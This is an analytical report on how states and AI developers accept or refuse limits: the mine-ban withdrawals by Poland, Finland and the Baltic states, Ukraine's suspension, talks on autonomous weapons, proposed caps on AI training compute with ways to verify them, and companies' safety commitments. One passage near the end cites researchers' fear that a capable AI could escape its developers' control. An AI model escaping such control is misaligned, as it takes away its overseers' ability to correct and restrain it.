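| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None announced |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Talks with Poland and Ukraine about production |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
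| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers |

SIPRI's summary swaps the last two exit dates. The UN notices for Finland and Poland (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) confirm the dates in the table.

Of the five, Poland and Finland had each destroyed about a million mines, while the Baltic armies were new and had only a few thousand between them. Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15 to leave, according to the Ukrainian outlet prm.ua, so the decision had support well beyond the governing parties.

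### How useful are mines now?

The governments say little in their official papers about how mines would help them. Poland argues in its notice that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Calibre Defence's *Poland and Baltic states to leave Ottawa Treaty* quotes the four defence ministers as writing that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern flank.

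The better argument for withdrawing, which the papers mostly leave implicit, is that a small army cannot post soldiers along the whole of a long border. Asymmetry matters less, because a Polish minefield would slow Russian infantry just as much if Russia had no mines of its own.

Tollefsen and Evans, who head two units at the International Committee of the Red Cross, replied in November 2025 that anti-personnel mines are obsolete. They accept that the mines once helped armies push attackers towards places where artillery could hit them, stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-tank mines, and guard ground that had few defenders. But they argue that other weapons now do these jobs better. Drones and sensors can watch the ground, guided weapons can hit whatever appears there, and a commander can redirect both, whereas a minefield stays where it is. Attackers can also clear a path through mines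 faster than before, using explosive line charges and remote-controlled machines.

Minefields can endanger the army that lays them. Australian troops in Vietnam laid an 11-kilometre barrier minefield in Phuoc Tuy province. Between 1967 and 1971, mines of the type used there killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, around a tenth of all Australian casualties in the war. Viet Cong fighters had dug up many of these mines from the barrier and laid them elsewhere.

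According to Tollefsen and Evans, some border terrain in the departing states already favours the defender. Marshes slow infantry and vehicles for much of the year, while floods and snow can shift mines or stop them working. Sensors have monitored snowbound borders north of the 60th parallel year-round. This is a fair objection to laying mines in a bog, but sensors only detect intruders, and defenders still have to be close enough, or have enough ammunition, to stop a company of infantry.

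Their argument about cost is weaker. They compare an American artillery shell that scatters anti-personnel mines, which cost $4,490 in 1985 (about $13,500 in 2025 prices), with commercial surveillance systems at around $2,000, though they concede that the two are not directly comparable. Each shell holds 36 mines, or about $375 a mine, and a simple mine buried by hand costs far less. Their argument is stronger when they count the cost of clearing the mines after a war, but a defence ministry buying mines may never have to pay that.

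Analysts can't easily isolate the effect of anti-personnel mines in Ukraine, though the war there should be the best evidence of their military value. Tollefsen and Evans say that Russian and Norwegian defence analyses of the first 1,000 days give no significant evidence that the mines brought a measurable advantage. They also say that reports seldom distinguish anti-personnel from anti-vehicle mines. If so, the reports could easily have missed an advantage, and the lack of evidence in them is only a weak reason to think there was none.

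The governments face the same gap in the evidence. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* reports that Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complained that during Poland's withdrawal nobody had presented data showing that these mines stopped Russian troops. He said military experts credited several belts of defences working together. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, thinks the governments wanted to show their people that they were doing something. She asked in The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* how mines could protect anyone from drones.

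Mines can't stop drones, but infantry still has to take the ground. In Ukraine, drones have also become a way of laying mines. Russian forces modified commercial quadcopters to scatter them around Kherson, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025), and Ukraine now uses drone-delivered mines. The two armies with the most experience of drone warfare have gone to some trouble to keep laying mines. They could both be mistaken about the value of mines, but their behaviour counts against the claim that drones have made them pointless.

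Anti-personnel mines probably still help a thinly spread defence, mostly by protecting anti-tank mines and slowing infantry under fire. Neither the governments nor their critics have shown how much worse off Finland or Poland would be with the best substitutes. Only the two countries' armies can make that comparison, which would measure how much they depend on the mines militarily.

### What the leavers have ordered

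Poland's plan is by far the largest. In March 2026, within weeks of leaving, it announced that it would acquire 14.7 million anti-personnel mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). That is more than ten times the number it destroyed as a member. Poland's borders with Russia and Belarus are a little over 600 kilometres long, so this would be more than 20,000 mines per kilometre, though some are presumably for reserve stocks. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

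Tusk has said that Poland wants to be able to mine its borders within 48 hours of a threat, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. If Poland lays mines only in response to a threat, they will stay in depots in peacetime and pose little danger to civilians. Production was expected to begin as early as the end of 2026, according to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2026*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

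Finland's million mines would roughly restore the old stock, though the expected start of production has moved. In July 2025 Lehto of Reuters reported that officials expected Finland and Lithuania to begin making mines in 2026. ABC Color gives 2027 for Finland, and *Landmine Monitor 2026* gives 2028. These dates may refer to different stages of the work, but if the latest is right, Finland will make its first mine about three years after deciding to leave. The treaty's notice period accounts for six months of that. For a state that has destroyed its stock and closed its production lines, rebuilding causes more of the delay than the notice period does.

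Lithuania's plans also seem to have slipped. Brussels Signal (2025) expected it to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026, but in November 2026 Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) still listed Lithuania, Finland and Latvia among states that intended to develop or acquire them. Estonia has regained the right to have mines but has not announced any plan to buy them, which suggests that it left partly to keep its options open or to act with its neighbours.

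### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was already at war. In late June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree that put the country on course to withdraw, according to AFP's *Ukraine withdraws from anti-landmine treaty* (2025). Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* reports that, since a withdrawal would have had no effect until the fighting ended, 299 members of parliament voted instead to suspend the country's participation in the treaty until Russia's aggression stops completely.

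The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces the single-sentence notice that Ukraine sent on 18 July. In it, Ukraine said it had decided to suspend the operation of the treaty from 17 July "in accordance with the provisions of the Vienna Convention", without specifying which provisions. Ukrainian Military Pages' *Ukraine Officially Halts Compliance with Anti-Personnel Mine Ban* (2025) reports that the explanation accompanying the Ukrainian law was a fundamental change of circumstances, namely Russia's full-scale invasion.

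The Vienna Convention recognises that ground, and a state that can use it to end a treaty can also use it to suspend one. Ukraine can also argue that no article of the mine ban forbids suspension. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform what they still have to do. The first condition is the hardest for Ukraine to meet. The mine ban applies "under any circumstances", and its withdrawal clause expressly covers a member at war, so its drafters clearly foresaw that a member might be fighting when it wanted mines.

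Ukraine cannot use Russia's use of mines to justify suspending the Ottawa Convention. The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty when another member seriously breaks it, but Russia is not a member of the Ottawa Convention. Even if it were, the rule would not apply, because it excludes provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* concludes that Ukraine remains legally bound. The legal case against the suspension looks strong, but it leaves a country under invasion with fewer choices than its neighbours at peace, which lawfully withdrew with six months' notice.

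In December 2025, the treaty's members rejected Ukraine's suspension. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) affirms that the treaty does not allow it. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland had sent formal objections to the UN Secretary-General, and Australia, Britain, France, Ireland and New Zealand had responded in other ways. Norwegian People's Aid had warned that accepting a suspension would let any state set aside its duties in wartime, and its *States Parties Affirm* describes the negotiations as difficult. The members called on Ukraine to "further engage" and proposed a dialogue. They imposed no penalty, and Ukraine has continued to make and use mines.

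### What leaving cost in reputation

The Stimson Center wrote in March 2025 of "widespread criticism and outrage" at the first announcement of the five withdrawals. Human Rights Watch reports that by December at least 22 members, the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates had expressed deep concern, and at least 80,000 people had signed a petition. But 22 is only about one in eight of the treaty's members.

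At the December meeting the members jointly "noted with regret" that the five had decided to leave, and added that the five were exercising their national sovereignty. The wording may have been gentle partly because all five attended and none had yet left. In October 2026 the campaign against mines was still asking governments, including those of Germany, France and Britain, to open high-level talks with Finland and Poland before production began.

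No government is publicly known to have cut trade, aid or military cooperation with the five. Their allies needed them on NATO's eastern border and had little wish to punish them. Portal Obronny even mentioned reports that Latvia wanted to use EU funds to buy mines. The five are also fairly rich and give money for mine clearance rather than depend on it, so the treaty's other members had little leverage over them through its usual material rewards.

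The five also protected their reputation for keeping promises by using the withdrawal clause. They gave notice and waited until the treaty no longer bound them before buying mines. They lost some standing as supporters of disarmament, but a government deciding whether to trust Finland on another treaty learned mainly that Finland gives proper notice. Ukraine took a greater risk with its reputation for compliance, but sympathy for a country under attack limited the damage.

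### Did Lithuania's exit encourage the others?

One explanation for the withdrawals is that Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty showed how other members would react. They expressed regret and did little else, so Lithuania's neighbours could have concluded that leaving the mine ban would also have few consequences. The dates are consistent with this explanation, since Tusk spoke the day after Lithuania's exit took effect and the four ministers followed eleven days later.

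The other view is that all five were responding to the same threat. This explains well which states left. Six NATO members have a land border with Russia, and five of them left the mine ban treaty. No member without such a border did, though each could also see how little Lithuania had suffered. If the mild consequences of leaving had been enough to persuade governments, some with less to fear from Russia should have left too.

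Norway, the sixth, decided in 2025 to stay in the treaty. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, so its army may need mines less than Finland's. It had also hosted the conference that adopted the ban, so it had more standing to lose by leaving. A border with Russia was therefore not enough to make a member leave, but it is unclear from this case which of the two differences decided the matter.

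A common threat explains the timing less well. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but for more than two years none of the five moved to leave. Two possible reasons for the change in early 2025 are Lithuania's example and doubts, which arose in the same weeks, about whether the new Trump administration would defend Europe. Finland's debate had begun in November 2024, when Lithuania had given notice but not yet left, and General Jaakkola's argument was about Russian tactics.

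The leavers did not cite Lithuania's exit as an influence in their formal explanations or their ministers' joint statement, although governments would hardly admit to having checked how much criticism they could expect. The mild response to that exit may have made the decision easier. It probably helped more that the four ministers announced the decision together, because critics had to divide their attention among several governments, and no government had to be the first to leave the mine ban on its own.

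## Whether states that rely on AI would accept limits on it

Critics of landmines recommend drones and sensors as substitutes, but some drones can now choose their own targets, and governments are arguing over whether to limit those too. A treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict one military use of AI. Diplomats have discussed these weapons for 13 years and have a draft to work from. A more ambitious cap on the most capable AI systems, whatever their purpose, exists only in researchers' proposals.

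### Votes on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. A drone that a pilot steers over a video link is not autonomous. Some autonomous weapons use simple sensors and no AI, and an anti-personnel mine arguably fits the definition, since it attacks whoever steps on it.

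The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and support has hardly changed. The committee approved the resolution by 164 votes to 5 in 2023 and by 163 to 5 on 29 October 2026, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported the votes in the years between as 161 to 3 in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and 156 to 5 in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December. On 1 December 2025 it adopted that year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

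The countries voting against have changed more than the vote totals. The United Nations lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting against in the 2023 committee, with China and Israel among the eight that abstained. The United States neither voted against nor abstained. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine that abstained. India no longer voted against. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that on a separate resolution about military AI in general, the United States voted yes in 2024 and no in 2025. The timing suggests that the change of president in January 2025 mattered more than any new dependence on the weapons.

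### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines autonomous weapons. Their mandate left open whether an eventual agreement would be legally binding. More than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

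The review conference of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st, considered whether limits on autonomous weapons should be legally binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Halfway through the week 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention's members decide by consensus, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

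Before the conference, the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while the Red Cross and campaigners wanted talks to finish within one year. The members settled on two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. But under the consensus rule, any state that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028.

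Russia also fought over procedure. *ONU prepara regras para controlar desenvolvimento de 'robôs assassinos' até 2028* (Dias, 2026) reports that Russia's objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. According to Excélsior, Russia wanted to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. Some of its obstruction therefore had little to do with autonomous weapons.

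*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, says in its full title that campaigners must take the issue elsewhere. Canada did this for landmines, and Norway for cluster munitions, after the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, failed to ban them. A hundred states could probably agree on a treaty within a year or two, but the armies furthest ahead with autonomous weapons would stay outside it.

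### What the six states build and say

Public information rarely shows how much a human was involved in a particular attack, so the examples below show which weapons these states have or are developing, not how autonomously they use them. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it.

| State | Position, late 2026 | Examples of what it builds or uses |
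|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules | Ship defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically; a programme announced in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones |
| Russia | Opposes binding rules | Attack drones, including one that Ukrainian intelligence says picks its own targets |
| China | Abstained; favours a binding treaty when conditions are ripe | Drone swarms; AI to speed up military decisions |
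| India | Voted no in 2023, but was not among the opponents in 2026; has called a binding treaty premature | Israeli and Indian loitering munitions |
| Israel | Opposes binding rules | The Harpy, which searches for enemy radars and dives on them without a further order |
| Ukraine | Backs a protocol or is open to one | Drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a pilot has chosen |

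Military dependence is consistent with most of the entries in the table. The United States, Russia and Israel have advanced programmes and oppose binding rules. China's position is harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls it calculated ambiguity, because China can support a treaty in principle and decide for itself when conditions have matured. In 2018 China also proposed a very narrow definition of unacceptable weapons, which covered only those that, among other things, could not be switched off. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban on it.

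Ukraine looks like an exception. It depends on drones more than almost any other country, yet the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. This is probably partly because a human still picks the target for most of its drones, so a treaty might not cover them. Ukraine also relies on European governments that mostly want binding rules, and being open to talks commits it to very little. Even if it joined a treaty, it might suspend its obligations if they became inconvenient in wartime, as it did with the mine ban.

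How much an army needs autonomous weapons depends on how well the substitute works, usually a drone with a human pilot. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone. Russia and Ukraine have responded with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits range and can snag. If jamming keeps improving faster than the alternatives to autonomy, armies will depend more on it, and a treaty will be harder to conclude in 2028 than it was in 2026.

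The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Under those terms, the United States could probably keep its ship defences and Israel its Harpy, much as Germany kept its sensor-fused shell under the cluster munitions treaty. So these two governments seem to be protecting weapons they may want later more than those they already use, as Lithuania did when it left that treaty. Publicly, they and Russia argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. Armies once said the same about landmines, but mines kept killing farmers for decades after wars ended despite that law.

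A ban would also be very hard to inspect. The same drone can be piloted or autonomous depending on its software, and an army could change the software after the inspectors left. To know beforehand whether a drone was autonomous, inspectors would have to read its targeting code, which would show an enemy how to fool it. Secretly keeping the ability to launch thousands of drones that need no radio link could greatly help an attacker, unlike hiding a few mines.

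### What a cap would limit

Companies train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Under a cap as usually proposed, governments would forbid any training run that exceeds a chosen number of arithmetic operations. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

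Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap of this kind and points out that progress would continue under it, because developers would still find better data and more efficient methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the run in the example after three years with about 3,700 of the same chips. A fixed cap would therefore restrain developers less each year, and a falling cap would require inspectors to look for ever smaller projects.

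Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign. This group includes the two leading AI powers but not Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which make most of the advanced chips, their memory and much of the equipment used to produce them. Without these three, a non-member could more easily buy what it needed to overtake the members. Finke expects the signatories to press other states to join, because he thinks the most important risks threaten all of humanity, but he designs the agreement for the harder case where some refuse.

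A cap on AI would restrict the United States more than China in the early years. The United States, which Finke estimates is about seven months ahead, would have to hold back, while China could keep improving its models until it reached the cap. The cap's value to China would depend on whether China expected to stay behind without it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have not discussed a cap in public, but in September 2026 they agreed to talk. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. Five days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents.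 ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers simply to AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides were setting up. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. No separate November round of the dialogue seems to have been made public.

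Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged joint work to keep AI under human control. Even under the agreement Bessent described, a single drone attack would presumably not count as a major operation, so neither army would have to give up anything in the table above.

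By early December, the dialogue had produced an unwritten understanding and a plan for a warning channel, but no limit on any AI system. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argued that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

Washington also has an alternative to a treaty. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent in other countries. Export controls limit China's computing power but not America's, so a government that thinks they work has little reason to accept a cap on both. Bessent says China is probably many years behind in making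 its own chips. If China catches up sooner, the United States will have more reason to want a treaty, but China may have less.

### Inspecting data centres

Like battleships, the largest data centres are hard to hide, because they take months to build and satellites can see their huge power supplies and cooling equipment. But nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check compliance with a cap, inspectors would have to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, which are training a model, and how many operations each training run has used.

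Full access would reveal much more. Inspectors who could examine a running model might copy its weights, which would give a rival the product of the whole training run. They might also see training methods, customers' data and work for armies or intelligence agencies, and learn which cables or cooling plants to sabotage. This transparency–security trade-off is unusually severe for weights because a thief can use a stolen copy at once, whereas someone who has seen a missile still has to build one.

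Even a count of chips could be sensitive. If China has fewer advanced chips than its rivals suppose, inspection would expose a weakness. Britain had a similar fear between the wars, when its stores were empty. If China has more chips than supposed, perhaps through smuggling, the United States would learn from inspection which controls to tighten. American companies already publish much about their sites, so a count would reveal less new information about the United States.

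Several proposals are meant to prove compliance while revealing less. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that each chip should occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The owner would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would check that fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched that record. A fingerprint does not disclose the weights. When a check required the weights themselves, both sides could run it on a trusted computer that stayed in the owner's building.

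Inspectors need to examine only a small sample of chips. If a forbidden run uses a share *f* of a country's chips and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance that they miss it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a run on 1 per cent of the chips, a sample of 300 leaves about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. But inspectors can't sample chips in a data centre they don't know about, so the scheme also needs reliable records of who bought every advanced chip.

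Other researchers propose restricting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly, while those that run models for customers can work in smaller groups. Inspectors could check the hardware that limits these connections without reading any code, a little like using the X-ray device at the Soviet missile factory. However, developers are learning to train models with less communication between chips. A growing part of training also looks much like ordinary use, because the model attempts tasks and the results are scored.

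Finke also mentions proposals under which signatories would hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. This would enforce a cap while revealing little to rivals, but it would also let them switch off systems on which a state's economy or army relied. Many governments would probably like that risk even less than the risk of spying. Finke assumes that no such arrangement exists.

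None of these methods has supported an agreement between rival states. Some look promising enough that inspection may not be the decisive obstacle, if governments develop and test them before they need them. The missile scanner took years of negotiation as well as engineering.

### When a cap should end

A government is unlikely to accept a cap on AI without knowing how the cap could end. Finke surveyed several earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Washington naval treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none had conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single dissatisfied member may leave.

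Finke separates conditions for raising the cap from those for ending it, and judges each by four tests. In order of priority, a good condition should reflect whether AI has become safe enough, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. The tests conflict, because a fixed date is easy to verify but arrives whether or not AI is safe. Developers who expected a cap to expire on a known date could also spend the years before it preparing for a rush.

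A council of safety experts could judge the danger directly, but its members and the governments might weigh unemployment, misuse and loss of control differently. Governments might then see the council's power over the cap as a loss of sovereignty and refuse to join. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the hardest question, though a government might accept a few years of restraint more readily than a permanent rule.

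Finke proposes that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. He imagines a non-member that has fallen well behind but then acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a very large centre is 12 months, but the fastest so far took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the non-member could start training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

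Finke says the figure assumes that members cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's expansion and that construction times stay as they are. It also assumes that members notice the building work promptly. If they took two months to notice, the outsider would have a two-month head start, although a member that still had its data centres could begin its own run as soon as it left.

A four-month notice period does less to protect members from one another. If the United States gave notice, China would have four months to prepare, less than Finke's estimate of the gap between them. A short notice period therefore makes a cap easier for the leading country to accept but less valuable to the one behind. A longer period, perhaps with an exception for a sudden threat from a non-member, would divide the risk more evenly.

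Finke thinks that without shared control of the hardware, great powers would comply with limits on AI mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation would matter most if states with advanced AI still gained from trading with states without it, and he is unsure that they would. A country that expected AI to make it rich and secure on its own would have less need for a good reputation.

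### Restraint without a treaty

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do alone. If other governments believed that American AI would soon threaten their survival, they might attack first. The United States could try to reassure them that, even if it gained such power, it would not use it against them. This would work more like a rule on use than a weapons ban, because the United States could keep developing AI.

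A promise is credible only if breaking it would be unattractive or impossible. Patell and Guest describe costly signals, such as public pledges that would embarrass a government if it broke them, and "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the ability to do harm. They warn that AI might bring so much power that penalties which seem heavy today would become trivial, and that the people in charge, or their intentions, might change. American voters also might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival.

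They conclude that reassurance is very hard if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. To take illustrative numbers, a rival might see a 30 per cent chance that AI can give such power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 20 per cent chance that it would then destroy its rivals. The combined risk is 3 per cent. A signal that halved the last figure would lower the combined risk to 1.5 per cent, which could be enough to make war look like the worse choice. Imperfect reassurance may therefore still be useful.

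A state could adopt this kind of restraint without a rival's agreement and perhaps without inspectors. It would not reduce accidents, though, because the United States would keep building the systems that might cause them. Patell and Guest argue that governments should compare this option with others, but do not claim it is the best.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

A cap on AI would differ from the earlier treaties because AI also has civilian value. An army in peacetime loses little by having no landmines, but a country that limits AI may give up growth and medical advances every year. Finke compares this with environmental treaties and expects signatories to care a lot about when the limits end. Vaynman and Volpe argue that mixed civilian and military use also makes inspection more intrusive, though Coe and Vaynman think civilian sites are less risky to open. On balance,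 the civilian value of AI makes a cap less likely. It matters less for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which could forbid particular weapons and leave commercial drones alone.

The military value of the most advanced AI is uncertain, which can make governments more or less willing to accept limits. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, because its owner would also have to escape devastating retaliation. Watts found that armies resist rules most when they have already built a weapon into their operations, so an early limit should be easier to accept. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had used them widely. But a government that thinks AI might decide a future war will fear even a small chance that a rival will cheat, and will want to avoid limits on its own AI. American policy in 2026 suggests that this fear currently outweighs the reasons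 to accept limits, so uncertainty probably makes acceptance less likely while two countries are racing.

An AI system may also endanger the country that builds it. Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI could escape its developers' control, and Finke treats this as a reason for states to want a mutual limit. A government that would otherwise like to be the only one with a weapon might then prefer that nobody had it. Suppose a state would gain *G* from leading alone rather than accepting a mutual cap, would lose *L* in a catastrophe, and would raise the chance of catastrophe by *d* if it went ahead. It should prefer the cap when *dL* is greater than *G*. If *L* is 100 times *G*, that is true whenever *d* exceeds 1 per cent.

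This makes acceptance more likely, but only if governments believe it. Finke assumes that signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and cites a public statement by leading figures in the field, who do not run governments. VOA reports that Trump has called AI "almost completely good" and opposes any "globalist regulation", although Mint reports him saying that he and Xi both want rules. In the same month, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humans might not keep control of systems far more capable than themselves.

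Biological weapons are the closest precedent for a weapon that endangers its owner, because a disease can spread back to the country that releases it. The United States renounced them in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because they were so unpredictable. The Soviet Union, however, continued its secret programme for more than a decade after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet leaders evidently feared falling behind more than they feared the danger to their own citizens.

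## Whether AI developers accept binding safety commitments

Soviet leaders kept their biological weapons programme because they feared falling behind, and AI companies give a similar reason for not slowing down. The explanation of why states refuse weapons bans may therefore also apply to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Applied to them, it becomes the following argument:

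1. A developer depends on frontier models (the most capable ones of the day) much as a state depends on a weapon.
2. Restraint costs a developer most when its rivals are free to carry on.
3. A better reputation is worth enough to pay for cheap promises but not for expensive ones.
4. Developers will therefore accept expensive limits only if their rivals have to accept them too.

Developers vary in how much they depend on frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little else, while Google, Meta and Microsoft have older businesses that could survive a year without a new model. A lead in AI also disappears faster than most military advantages, since a model may lose its customers to a better one within months, while a mine can still work after decades in a depot. But a company that falls behind loses money and perhaps its independence, much less than a country can lose in a war.

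Dependence seems to explain AI companies' choices less well than it explains states' choices. Google, Meta and Microsoft have other businesses, which should make them the most willing to accept limits, but Meta has been one of the most reluctant. Anthropic, which has no other business, has made some of the most expensive promises. This is weak evidence because there are so few companies, but it suggests that the views of a company's leaders can matter as much as its dependence.

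Restraint costs a developer more when its rivals are not bound by the same limits. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and earns an extra $500 million for each month of that lead. If it alone delays its next model by six weeks, it gives up about $750 million, but if both delay by six weeks, it keeps its whole lead.

### What developers have promised

The table lists the main commitments of 2023 to 2026, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

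| Commitment | Who accepted | Who refused or held back | Legal force | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Anthropic in 2023, then 11 other companies | Many smaller developers have none | None at first; California now requires one | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 |
| Let outsiders test models | Seven companies at the White House in 2023 | No public refusals known | None | Seven companies backed independent assessments in Paris in November 2026 |
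| Follow the EU code of practice | 21 listed companies, plus xAI for safety only | Meta | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Meta signed a different EU code in 2026 |
| Hire an auditor who reports to a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft attended the signing but did not sign | None | Target dates of December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Admit evaluators with an employee's access | Anthropic, OpenAI | Leaders of xAI and Google DeepMind praised the plan, with no matching pledge reported | None | An evaluator published findings on Anthropic in November 2026 |
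| Delay training or release | OpenAI, Anthropic | Elon Musk of xAI said research was unlikely to slow | None | Anthropic moved its next training run to January 2027 |

Seven companies promised outside testing in 2023, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Accepting evaluators inside the company is a more demanding commitment than accepting occasional audits, because evaluators see more than a visiting auditor and may learn of a failure on the day it happens.

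A legally binding safety commitment can still cost a developer little. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The delays of 2026 probably cost far more, though they had no legal force.

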